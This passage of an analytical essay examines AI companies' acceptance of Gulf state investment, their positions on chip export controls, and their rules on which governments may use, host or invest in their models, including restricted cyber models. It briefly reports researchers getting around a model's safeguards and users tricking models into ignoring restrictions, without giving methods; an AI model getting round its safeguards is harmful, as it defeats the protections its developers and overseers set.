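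Replaceability can also be a reason for taking a morally doubtful opportunity. MacAskill (2014) challenges the common view that charity work is the most ethical career. He points out that a charity worker's impact is only what she achieves beyond what someone else would have achieved in her job. Someone in a lucrative but controversial career may do more good by giving away money that his replacement would have kept. Anthropic can argue similarly that it spends more of an investor's money on safety than a rival would. But it also spends a great deal on the same chips as its rivals, and the argument doesn't support that spending.

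Arms sales may be the closest comparison. British officials have often argued that if Britain didn't sell weapons to a repressive government, another country would. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, calls this the inconsequence argument and replies that such sales often do harm the regime's victims. They can do so through the message they send. It may matter to an imprisoned Emirati dissident that even a company that warns about AI-powered repression was willing to do business with his jailers.

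*The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines a more ambitious defense of British arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen, which is that they put Britain in a position to limit the harm the Saudis do. Anthropic can't easily use this defense. A government that depends on British weapons has a reason to listen to Britain, but in the Gulf deals the investors would have influence over Anthropic, because it may want more money from them. That is why Amodei worried about their soft power.

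### Tainted money

In 1905, the Congregational minister Washington Gladden objected when his church's foreign missions board accepted $100,000 from the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, because he thought Rockefeller had made his fortune dishonestly. The usual defense of accepting such money is that it will do more good with the charity than with the donor.

That defense works much better for gifts than for investments. Rockefeller was $100,000 poorer after his gift. A fund that buys shares expects a profit, so if Anthropic succeeds, the ruler ends up with more money than he started with. Anthropic has to argue that the good it can do with the money in the meantime outweighs any harm he does with the larger sum later.

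A donor can also gain respectability from a gift. In 2019, writing about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's gifts to MIT, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that an institution that takes money from such a person should at least keep it anonymous, so that the donor can't use it to improve his reputation. MGX was free to advertise its investment in Anthropic and did so.

### The critics' and defenders' best cases

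Critics can argue that a limit doesn't constrain a company if it loosens whenever competitors go further. In early 2024, Anthropic's founders turned away Saudi money. By mid-2025 the company was seeking money from the UAE and Qatar, and Amodei justified this partly by saying that rivals had done worse. A company that promises only to be less objectionable than its competitors lets them decide what it may do. If every lab follows this rule, then whenever the boldest lab goes further, the others can follow part of the way and still call themselves careful.

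The best answer to this would be a limit that Anthropic kept after its rivals had crossed it. It has kept one so far, since it had no known data center in the Gulf as of December 2026. It has also shown that it will sometimes accept a disadvantage alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's prospectus in October that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development unless the whole industry did. But a month later, The National reported that Amodei was delaying the next Claude model.

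Defenders can argue that refusing would let less careful companies take Anthropic's place, as happens in other industries. Human rights campaigners pressed the Canadian oil company Talisman to leave Sudan, where oil revenue was helping to pay for a civil war. Talisman sold its share to India's state oil company in 2003. Production continued, and the new owner was less sensitive to the campaigners' pressure.

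This argument holds for Anthropic only if the company would have fallen behind without Gulf money. In July 2025, when the company was much smaller, Amodei had some reason to fear that. QIA's investment in the $13 billion round that September may have made a real difference.

The argument for taking Gulf money is much weaker for 2026. The February round raised $30 billion, so $900 million from MGX would have been only 3% of it. By October, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised, according to Mowshowitz. It could have stopped selling shares to Gulf funds at the start of the year without losing its place at the frontier. Instead it sold to both QIA and MGX in February and again in May, even though the reason Amodei had given his staff no longer applied.

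### How the memo's predictions have fared

Several of Amodei's claims were specific enough to check.

| What Amodei expected | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The region has at least $100 billion to invest | Correct. Bloomberg Law reported a target of that size for MGX alone. |
| Staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf money | Plausible for 2025, but probably wrong for 2026. |
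| Anthropic could raise many billions without giving up anything else | Unclear. There is no known concession, but the amounts are undisclosed. |
| Hopes of future investment would give the funds soft power | No public sign of it. Anthropic reported the misuse linked to the UAE even though MGX was a shareholder. |
| Companies would keep getting closer to Gulf governments | Correct. In November 2026, Sam Altman signed energy and government deals in the UAE during a push for Gulf funding, according to Al-Monitor, which also covered *What Anthropic's record $81 billion IPO means for Gulf investors* (2026). |
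| The deals would enrich dictators | Correct, at least on paper. |
| Critics would accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy | Correct. Kurko and Futurism criticized the plan at once, and Biddle was still doing so a year later. |
| Selling models in the region would be purely positive | Wrong, if the operation that Sergie described counts as a result of such sales. |

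## Supporting chip export controls while taking Gulf money

Before Amodei told staff that Anthropic could take Gulf money without handing over chips, the company had told the US government who it thought should get chips. It has continued to give the government its views on this since QIA and MGX became shareholders, so there is a record of its position from before and after they invested.

### Anthropic's requests in early 2025

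In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost. Some commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in an essay reposted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He did not see DeepSeek's staff "themselves as adversaries," NBC DFW reported, but he called export controls "one of our most powerful tools" for keeping America ahead. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to take millions of chips to build, more than China could make or smuggle. He also wanted to stop sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits on exports to China.

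In March, Anthropic (2025) submitted recommendations for the White House's AI action plan. It repeated the request on the H20 and warned that some authoritarian regimes were "already actively courting American AI companies" with cheap energy. A footnote cited two articles about data centers in the Middle East. It said that if American developers moved their training or model weights to such countries, the host might steal the technology, disrupt it or use it to put pressure on the company.

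The Biden administration's diffusion rule was due to take effect on May 15. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were in its middle group of countries, which Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) calls Tier 2. In Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on April 29, the company asked the Trump administration to keep the rule and strengthen it:

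- The limits on computing power abroad should stay, because there would not be enough chips and electrical equipment to build in America and overseas at the same time.
- A country with a high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. It would have to align its export controls with America's, act against smuggling and remote use by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.
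- The government should consider lowering the size of order that Tier 2 buyers could place without a license, which was 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. Anthropic didn't propose a new figure.
- The agency that enforces export controls should get more money.

### What the thresholds would have meant for the Gulf

The table converts these limits into numbers of GB300 processors, the chips that G42 later got permission to buy. It counts each GB300 as two H100s and allows 2.5 kilowatts for each.

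| Limit or site | GB300 processors | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Largest order without a license (1,700 H100s) | 850 | 2 megawatts |
| Standard quota for a Tier 2 country through 2027 (about 50,000 H100s) | 25,000 | 63 megawatts |
| Anthropic's trigger for a government agreement (50,000 chips of any type) | 50,000 | 125 megawatts |
| Limit for one company with security approval (about 320,000 H100s) | 160,000 | 400 megawatts |
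| Stargate UAE, first phase | 80,000 | 200 megawatts |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 400,000 | 1,000 megawatts |

Under Anthropic's proposal, the UAE would have needed an agreement before it could fill even the first phase of Stargate UAE. This assumes that Washington rated the UAE a high smuggling risk, since Anthropic did not name the countries it had in mind. Saudi Arabia might have needed an agreement too. Humain's license covers 35,000 GB300s, which is below the threshold for needing one if each GB300 is a single processor and above it if each is a module of two. Qatar could have bought shares in Anthropic, but it would have faced the same requirement if it built a site of more than about 125 megawatts.

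Anthropic suggested letting Tier 2 countries with good security move up a tier and buy more chips, and it did not ask for a ban on Gulf data centers. The UAE has since made some progress toward meeting Anthropic's three conditions. Remote use is the weak point, because Washington gave G42 license-free access without first requiring a finished monitoring system.

None of the three conditions concerned how a government treats its own people. A Gulf police force could have used American chips to track dissidents without violating any condition. Anthropic's public case for controls was about China, theft and keeping the industry in America. Amodei's private memo was more direct than Anthropic's requests about the danger of authoritarian governments using Gulf data centers for their own ends.

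Anthropic also supported export controls on "certain model weights," which the diffusion rule included. Those controls would have affected any lab running its best models in Abu Dhabi, but not immediately, because no existing model met the threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Critics of the rule thought it would backfire. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that countries such as the UAE, India and Brazil would develop supply chains independent of the United States. This was a long-term risk, since China had few good chips to offer the UAE in 2025.

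### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI sent the White House its recommendations a week after Anthropic. It also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and retain three tiers of countries, but it proposed letting many more countries into the top tier. Countries would qualify by committing to "democratic AI principles" and using AI in ways that gave their citizens more freedom. The middle tier would be for countries that had failed to stop American chips from reaching China.

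On paper, this was stricter toward the Gulf monarchies than Anthropic's proposal in one respect, because access depended partly on how a government treats its people. The UAE, which Freedom House scores at 18 out of 100, would have had trouble qualifying for the top tier. OpenAI announced Stargate UAE two months later.

A company can consistently oppose chip sales to China and build in Abu Dhabi, provided that the chips stay out of Chinese hands. OpenAI could also say that it never proposed barring companies from building in middle-tier countries. But it had proposed easier access to chips as a reward for giving citizens more freedom, and then helped the UAE get large numbers of chips without that condition. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025 that he was glad the administration was dropping the diffusion rule, though he thought some limits were still necessary.

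### From the H20 to the "2028" paper

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 but said in July that it would allow them again. Anthropic objected in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, writing that strict export controls "remain crucial." It published this response two days after WIRED reported on the Gulf memo.

In December, three months after QIA's first investment, Anthropic's head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) asked the government to deny China both Nvidia's newest chips and the H200, an older chip that is much more powerful than the H20. He said that relaxing the controls would come to look like "strategic folly." He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power through subsidiaries in other countries. Six days after the testimony,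 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Anthropic made its longest argument for the controls in May 2026. In Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company describes two possible futures. In one, America and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI and set the rules for its use. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, and AI makes repression cheaper around the world. To get the first outcome, Anthropic asked for three things:

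1. Stop Chinese labs from obtaining American chips through smuggling or foreign data centers, and tighten controls on the machines that make chips.
2. Punish "distillation attacks," in which a lab collects a rival model's answers on a large scale and trains its own model to imitate them.
3. Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

US export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it, so Chinese companies have legally trained models on American chips in Southeast Asia. If Congress acted on the first request and closed this gap, the law would also apply to G42's data centers in the Gulf. But Anthropic no longer asked for any limit on how many chips a country like the UAE could have.

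The third request, that the government promote "trusted AI hardware" abroad, is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's warning a year earlier, in April 2025, about "the danger of offshoring AI infrastructure." The two positions are compatible if the hardware abroad is meant to serve local customers while the largest training sites stay in America, but Anthropic did not say so explicitly.

ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's views to religious faith and accuses it of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence." This is partly unfair, since Anthropic responds to the argument that controls push China to make its own chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The criticism fits better where Anthropic suggests that the people in China who call the controls futile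 are mainly officials and state media trying to influence Washington. That may well be their motive, but their argument could still be correct.

### Before and after the Gulf investments

The table sets Anthropic's statements on Gulf computing power beside the Gulf money it had taken at the time.

| Date | Statement | Gulf money received by Anthropic | What it meant for the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
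| March 2025 | Action plan submission | None | Warned against moving AI development to authoritarian countries |
| April 2025 | Diffusion rule comment | None | Asked for quotas and government agreements |
| July 2025 | The Gulf memo (private) | None, but about to seek it | Opposed large data centers |
| December 2025 | Chhabra's testimony | QIA | Did not discuss the Gulf |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | QIA | Advised caution about very large data centers |
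| May 2026 | The "2028" paper | QIA and MGX | Did not discuss the Gulf, but asked for limits on Chinese use of foreign data centers |
| June 2026 | Amodei's policy essay | QIA and MGX | Would let less democratic countries into a coalition if they rejected AI-powered repression |

Anthropic did not reverse its position after taking Gulf money, but its requests to Washington became less specific. Amodei repeated his warning about large data centers in January 2026, when Qatar was already a shareholder. The condition in his June essay is tougher in one way than anything in the 2025 submissions, because it concerns a government's treatment of its own citizens. But before the money arrived, Anthropic asked for numerical limits that would have slowed Stargate UAE, and it has published no comparable proposal since MGX invested.

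The timing fits the theory that Gulf investors made Anthropic more cautious, but it fits other explanations just as well. The administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025 and approved chips for G42 that November, so by 2026 a request for Gulf quotas had little chance of success. Anthropic was praising exports of American AI by December 2025, after the administration had made them official policy but before MGX's first known investment in an Anthropic funding round. Chhabra called for "American models running on American chips in American data centers" around the world. He was speaking to a subcommittee responsible for East Asia, which is enough to explain why he did not discuss Qatar.

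The July 2026 rule gave Anthropic its best opportunity to speak about the Gulf, but the company made no widely reported comment. The rule called for favorable review of MGX's applications, so MGX, an Anthropic shareholder, could also become a large buyer of chips. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the risks to national security.

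That is weak evidence about the investors' influence. Companies don't comment on most regulations, and Anthropic may have raised objections privately. The occasion also differed from the one in 2025. The Biden administration had invited comments on the diffusion rule before companies had to comply with it, whereas the July rule was final and took effect on July 10, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains.

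Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence is. Suppose someone starts out 30% sure that Gulf investors influence what Anthropic says about the region. Suppose also that Anthropic would stay silent about the rule 90% of the time if they did and 70% of the time if they didn't. After observing the silence, that person should be about 36% sure:

(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.36

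Some evidence also suggests that investors don't influence Anthropic's position on export controls. Abu Dhabi's ATIC had owned about 3% of Anthropic for a year when Anthropic asked for quotas on the UAE, although ATIC's payment for the stake had gone to FTX's creditors. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two weeks later Chhabra urged the Senate to block sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Anthropic was willing to oppose an investor that also made some of its chips, but it might be more willing to do that over China, which it considers the greatest danger, than over the Gulf.

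### Whether Anthropic uses computing power in the Gulf

Moving Anthropic's own work to the Gulf would be a much clearer change of position than saying less about the region. There is no public report of Anthropic building or renting a data center there. Its known large sites are in the United States, including the one Amazon runs in Indiana. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists a roughly $36 billion deal to lease Google's chips for sites reported to be in New York, Texas and Louisiana, among other places. It also reports that Anthropic's ten-year agreement with Amazon covers up to five gigawatts.

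These contracts don't rule out a Gulf connection, because a cloud company can spread its customers' work across many countries. Amazon sells access to Claude and has data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, so some requests to Claude could be processed in the Gulf even if Anthropic has no site there. That would expose the model's weights to some of the same risks as Stargate UAE. But it would add little to the host country's computing power, since Amazon would own the chips and could use them for other customers.

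### The charge of a double standard

In The Intercept in June 2026, Biddle pointed out that the "2028" paper left out Abu Dhabi's stake. He also accused Anthropic of a double standard for condemning China's use of AI for censorship and surveillance while a repressive monarchy owned part of the company. To Biddle, this suggested that Anthropic was "as calculating and ethically flexible as any of its competitors." He added that the United States already uses AI for intelligence and military purposes and against ethnic minorities, so Anthropic could not be objecting to those uses in themselves.

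Anthropic explained its focus on China in the paper, writing that the Chinese Communist Party was the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism" and that China was the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs near the frontier. The UAE has no comparable labs. A company can reasonably spend most of its effort on the larger danger, and Amodei thought a Gulf shareholder would not add to it because he distinguished capital from chips.

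That answers the complaint that Anthropic writes more about China than about Abu Dhabi, but not the complaint that it left out the stake. Anthropic also wrote that it was concerned about "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems," a wider standard than the one it applied.

A stronger version of Biddle's argument concerns exports. Anthropic complains that China's sale of surveillance technology "has enabled autocrats in other countries to more effectively stifle dissent." Yet it asks Washington to promote exports of American AI without saying that autocrats should get less of it or accept limits on how they use it. Surveillance is just as dangerous to an Emirati dissident if it runs on Nvidia chips instead of Huawei's. Anthropic's usage policy would not prevent such surveillance, because it doesn't cover chips that a government buys for itself.

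### The charge of self-interest

Nvidia and some US officials have made a different accusation, that Anthropic uses talk of danger to hold back its competitors. In June 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie and said he had never said anything like it. In October, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture," meaning it was trying to get rules written for its own benefit. He was referring mainly to its support for state AI laws rather than its position on chips.

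Anthropic stands to gain from chip controls. They weaken Chinese labs that sell cheaper models, and chips that Nvidia can't sell abroad may become available to American customers. Anthropic came close to saying so in its comment on the diffusion rule, where it noted that chip supply was limiting American labs. Nvidia stands to lose at least as much from the controls. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of H20s before the ban, according to the same comment.

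Anthropic's main reply is that it has given up money for its position. In September 2025 it barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese firms from using Claude. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Chhabra told senators that the company was putting national security ahead of its short-term profit. But the ban also protects Anthropic's business, because it makes it harder for Chinese labs to copy Claude through distillation.

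Limits on chip exports to the Gulf would now be a better test of Anthropic's motives than limits on exports to China. In early 2025, Gulf limits would have hurt OpenAI's plans without hurting Anthropic. Today they would also hurt MGX, an Anthropic investor, so Anthropic's support for them would be harder to dismiss as self-interest.

Nvidia also disputed Anthropic's evidence. After Anthropic described smugglers hiding processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packing chips with live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales." Both incidents happened, but the woman with the fake bump was carrying ordinary PC processors. Anthropic also cited a smuggler who sent China 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each. By Anthropic's own figures, an H100 costs more than $23,000, so those can't have been leading AI chips either.

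Anthropic had better evidence by 2026. Its "2028" paper cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China.

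## Which governments may invest in or use the models

Export controls determine which countries can buy advanced chips. Someone must also decide whether a foreign state's residents may use a lab's models, and whether its government may be a customer, host computing power, own shares in the lab, or use models that the lab considers too dangerous for general release. A country can be allowed some of these and refused others. Abu Dhabi's state funds own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, but neither company is known to have given the Emirati government a restricted hacking model.

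The table lists the rules that the two companies have published and the power that Washington holds over each decision.

| Decision | OpenAI's published rule | Anthropic's published rule | US government's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents may use the product | A country list, with no criteria | A country list, with only general reasons | Sanctions and export controls |
| The government may be a customer | Principles for security and police work, with no minimum standard | Tailored terms, at Anthropic's judgment | Sanctions and export controls |
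| The country may host computing power | Security conditions and coordination with Washington | None | Chip licenses |
| The state may own shares | None | None | CFIUS review |
| The government may use restricted models | The same principles as for other security work | Harm if the user's software were attacked, plus security requirements | Export controls on the models |

### Lists of supported countries

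Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists the countries where people may use Claude. OpenAI has a similar list for its API, the service that lets other companies build its models into their software. Both lists include the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, and leave out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Neither company requires a country to be a democracy, since both lists include Turkmenistan, one of the most closed dictatorships. Freedom House gave Saudi Arabia, which is on both lists, the same score in 2025 as China, which is on neither, 9 out of 100.

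OpenAI also offers its services in more than a dozen countries that are not on Anthropic's page. Most of them, including Afghanistan, Myanmar, Sudan and Nicaragua, are at war or under authoritarian rule.

Neither company has published criteria for adding a country, and an omission is not necessarily a judgment on a government. The list of 95 countries in VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada*, from Claude's first year, included the UAE but left out Saudi Arabia and Canada. Anthropic has since added both.

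### Customers with Chinese owners

Chinese companies got around Anthropic's regional restrictions by using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. In response, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) bars organizations that are controlled from an unsupported region through their ownership, wherever they operate. This includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

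A startup in Singapore with a 60% Chinese owner therefore can't use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore, but one with a 40% Chinese owner can, unless that owner controls it in some other way. A Chinese company can also control the startup indirectly. If it owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the startup, its economic share is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but it decides how the holding company votes. Anthropic's wording about control should cover this case, though Anthropic hasn't published a method for calculating indirect ownership.

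Anthropic blocks sales to Chinese firms on the grounds that governments like China's can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever the people there want. It also feared that these firms would use Claude to develop competing models. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the rule as the first such limit by an American AI company.

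The point about compulsion also applies to the Gulf. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so Emirati intelligence has little need for a law to get the company's help. The rule still doesn't bar G42, because the UAE is a supported country. Anthropic's announcement refers to "authoritarian regions," but only its word "adversarial" distinguishes China from the UAE. Rivalry with China is a good reason for a security rule, but a rule based on that rivalry isn't a rule against authoritarian governments.

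The rule covers Anthropic's customers, not its shareholders. Even if Anthropic applied the same threshold to investors, MGX would pass easily, since it probably owns about 2% of the company. Anthropic's founders applied a much stricter standard in 2024, when they rejected Saudi investment in a small, non-voting stake, but they never published that standard.

### Governments as customers

A clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to agree on different restrictions with "certain governmental customers." Anthropic may tailor these restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities if it judges the contract and its safeguards adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. Anthropic doesn't say which governments qualify, and the clause's wording doesn't limit it to the United States or to democracies.

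ConductAtlas' *Governmental Customer AUP Carve-Out*, an entry in an archive of companies' terms, warns that the clause permits "secret deals" with potentially looser rules. That reading is fair because Anthropic doesn't have to publish the terms. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* did describe some of the exceptions for US agencies, and there is no public report of such a contract with a Gulf government. A Gulf government's legal authority would be a poor guide to what it should be allowed to do, since an absolute monarch can make almost any surveillance legal.

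OpenAI published fuller criteria in July 2026 in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*. OpenAI writes that being an American ally or partner is "not enough on its own" and that some important partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework." The Gulf monarchies are obvious examples. OpenAI says it will also consider democratic governance, human rights, oversight, legal accountability and the risks of the particular project.

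OpenAI sets no minimum for any of these criteria, so it could accept or refuse the UAE without breaking its own rule. It expects its decisions to become precedents, as in common law, but promises to share them only within the company, so outsiders won't be able to check whether it treats similar governments alike.

The principles also rule out some uses for every partner, including mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI's definition of this includes "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring and retaliation against people for "the lawful exercise of rights." In the UAE, where insulting the rulers is a crime, officials could argue that a jailed critic had not exercised any right lawfully. OpenAI's ban on facilitating gross violations of human rights doesn't depend on local law, so it would give the company firmer grounds for refusing to help them.

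### The conditions of OpenAI for Countries

The principles cover national security and law enforcement. OpenAI for Countries, the program that produced Stargate UAE, has its own terms. When it launched the program, OpenAI (2025) offered governments help with building data centers, a customized ChatGPT for their citizens, and a national start-up fund financed by local money and OpenAI's. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, including its US sites. OpenAI would coordinate with the US government and hoped to start with ten projects. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) also pointed to a commercial motive, since OpenAI needs to expand abroad for its huge investments to pay off.

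OpenAI defined "democratic AI" in the announcement but did not require countries to act democratically to join. It offered to support countries that "would prefer to build on democratic AI rails," a preference any government can state.

The security conditions are firmer. In a separate paper on the program, OpenAI says that nobody will get access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. It also says it will assess the risks before deploying each new model, because some advanced models may be "incompatible with certain deployment environments." OpenAI could cite this policy to keep its strongest models out of Abu Dhabi, but it hasn't said which models or countries it has in mind.

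These conditions protect OpenAI's models from the host country but do much less to protect the people who live there. In November 2025, for instance, OpenAI began letting business customers in the UAE store their data in the country (Cabral, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out free data residency service for business users*). That helps companies comply with local rules but also puts their data within easier reach of Emirati courts and police.

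### How five countries fare

The next table compares four authoritarian states with France. The upper rows give the criteria a lab or the US government might use, and the lower rows give the results. The shareholdings come from Semafor and cover OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

| | China | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Qatar | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of government | One-party state | Absolute monarchy | Seven hereditary rulers | Hereditary emir | Democracy |
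| Relations with Washington | Rival | Security partner | Security partner | Security partner | Treaty ally |
| US rules on advanced AI chips | Tightest limits | License required | No license for approved buyers | License required | No license for most buyers |
| Security concerns Anthropic has published | Spying, military use, copying of Claude | Misuse of very large data centers | Misuse of very large data centers | Misuse of very large data centers | None |
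| On both supported-country lists | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies it majority-owns abroad may use Claude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known state-backed stakes | None | xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Anthropic, xAI | None |
| Government known to have a restricted hacking model | No | No | No | No | Yes, from OpenAI |

A country's relations with Washington predict its access to ordinary models much better than its form of government does. France does better than the Gulf states only in the last row. It is both a democracy and a closer US ally than they are, so that row doesn't show which of the two explains the difference.

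### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI and G42 were developing a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would further train an existing model, which is far cheaper than building a new one.

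The ordinary ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE, and users would see a notice when Emirati law blocked an answer. Altman was seeking another $50 billion at the time, and Albergotti noted that money from Abu Dhabi might be crucial again.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published the day the article appeared, sets out the company's rules for national versions. Under the rules that apply to every deployment, OpenAI will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

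Other rules apply only to products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. In these products, OpenAI may adapt ChatGPT's language or tone to a country but may not change "the substance or balance of facts presented." If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it must tell the user in each answer what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rulebook for how its models should behave, already separated consumer products from other deployments the previous October. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds a promise that, in products like ChatGPT, OpenAI will never intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages, the instructions a model receives before the user's question.

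Suppose someone in Dubai asks the ordinary ChatGPT about the mass trial of 84 people that began in 2023. If Emirati law forbids a full answer, ChatGPT may leave out the forbidden part but must tell the user it has done so. It may not present the government's account as the whole truth.

If an official asks the government's version the same question, OpenAI's promises about balance and notices don't clearly apply, because this isn't a consumer product. The chatbot could give only the state's account, without any notice, unless OpenAI decided that this was manipulation. The same gap would exist if G42 or a ministry offered the adapted model to the public through its own app, although it would then be much more natural to call the manipulation "scaled".

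Any foreign ministry wants its draft statements to follow government policy, and using such a chatbot for this deceives nobody. The danger is that officials or citizens would rely on it to find out what happened.

Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, since users can trick a model into ignoring its restrictions or run an uncensored one on their own devices. These workarounds help people who know that an answer is incomplete, so the notices that tell them are very important. OpenAI hasn't said what it would do if a government outlawed the notices, and it hasn't published a list of what the Emirati version may not discuss.

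### Foreign governments and the hacking models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners, mostly American companies, access to Claude Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing. The partners used the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic did not release it publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to selected users the same month. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), OpenAI also briefed the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, though this does not necessarily mean that those governments can use the model.

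Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose about 150 additional partner organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic selected organizations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and for most partners such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organization also had to meet security requirements. These criteria apply to organizations rather than governments, and Anthropic didn't name the countries. Enterprise DNA (2026), a secondhand source, named 14, all democracies on good terms with the United States.

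The table shows which governments are known to have received restricted models or agreed on access to them.

| Government | From OpenAI | From Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A cybersecurity and testing partnership | Mythos Preview in April, but not Mythos 5.1 before its release |
| European Union | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Mythos 5, for its cybersecurity agency, from September |
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and South Korea | Trusted Access for Cyber partnerships | Organizations reported in all but Poland, but no confirmed government access |
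| UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia | None known | None known |

MGX's shares in both companies have therefore not visibly given the UAE any access. In Anthropic's case, this may simply be because few Emirati organizations maintain software that much of the world relies on.

The European Commission spent weeks that spring asking Anthropic for access to Mythos without success, while OpenAI shared its own model with the Commission's AI Office, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI for Countries, said that labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety."

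In June, the US Commerce Department required a license to provide Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards for general use. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, it shut both models off for everyone.

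Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had tested weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls four days later. The order did not distinguish between allies and rivals or between democracies and dictatorships. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to use Mythos Preview but could not get access after the order, although some companies that already had access kept it, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*.

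The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it chooses, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Emirati official Omran Sharaf told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should help shape such controls instead of having them imposed.

Even close allies can't count on access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it, though comparable American organizations had received the model, according to the Financial Times report covered in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American labs were turning protectionist in line with the Trump administration. But OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so this may have been a one-off decision by Anthropic. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision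 or published criteria for which governments may test a model before release.

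## OpenAI's removal of its ban on military use

OpenAI's usage policy banned anyone from using its models for "military and warfare" purposes until January 10, 2024, when the company rewrote the policy and dropped the phrase. The ban covered every government and predated OpenAI's published criteria for choosing among them. Within eighteen months of the change, OpenAI was working with a weapons company on defense against drones and had a Pentagon contract that covered warfighting.

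### What the policy said before and after

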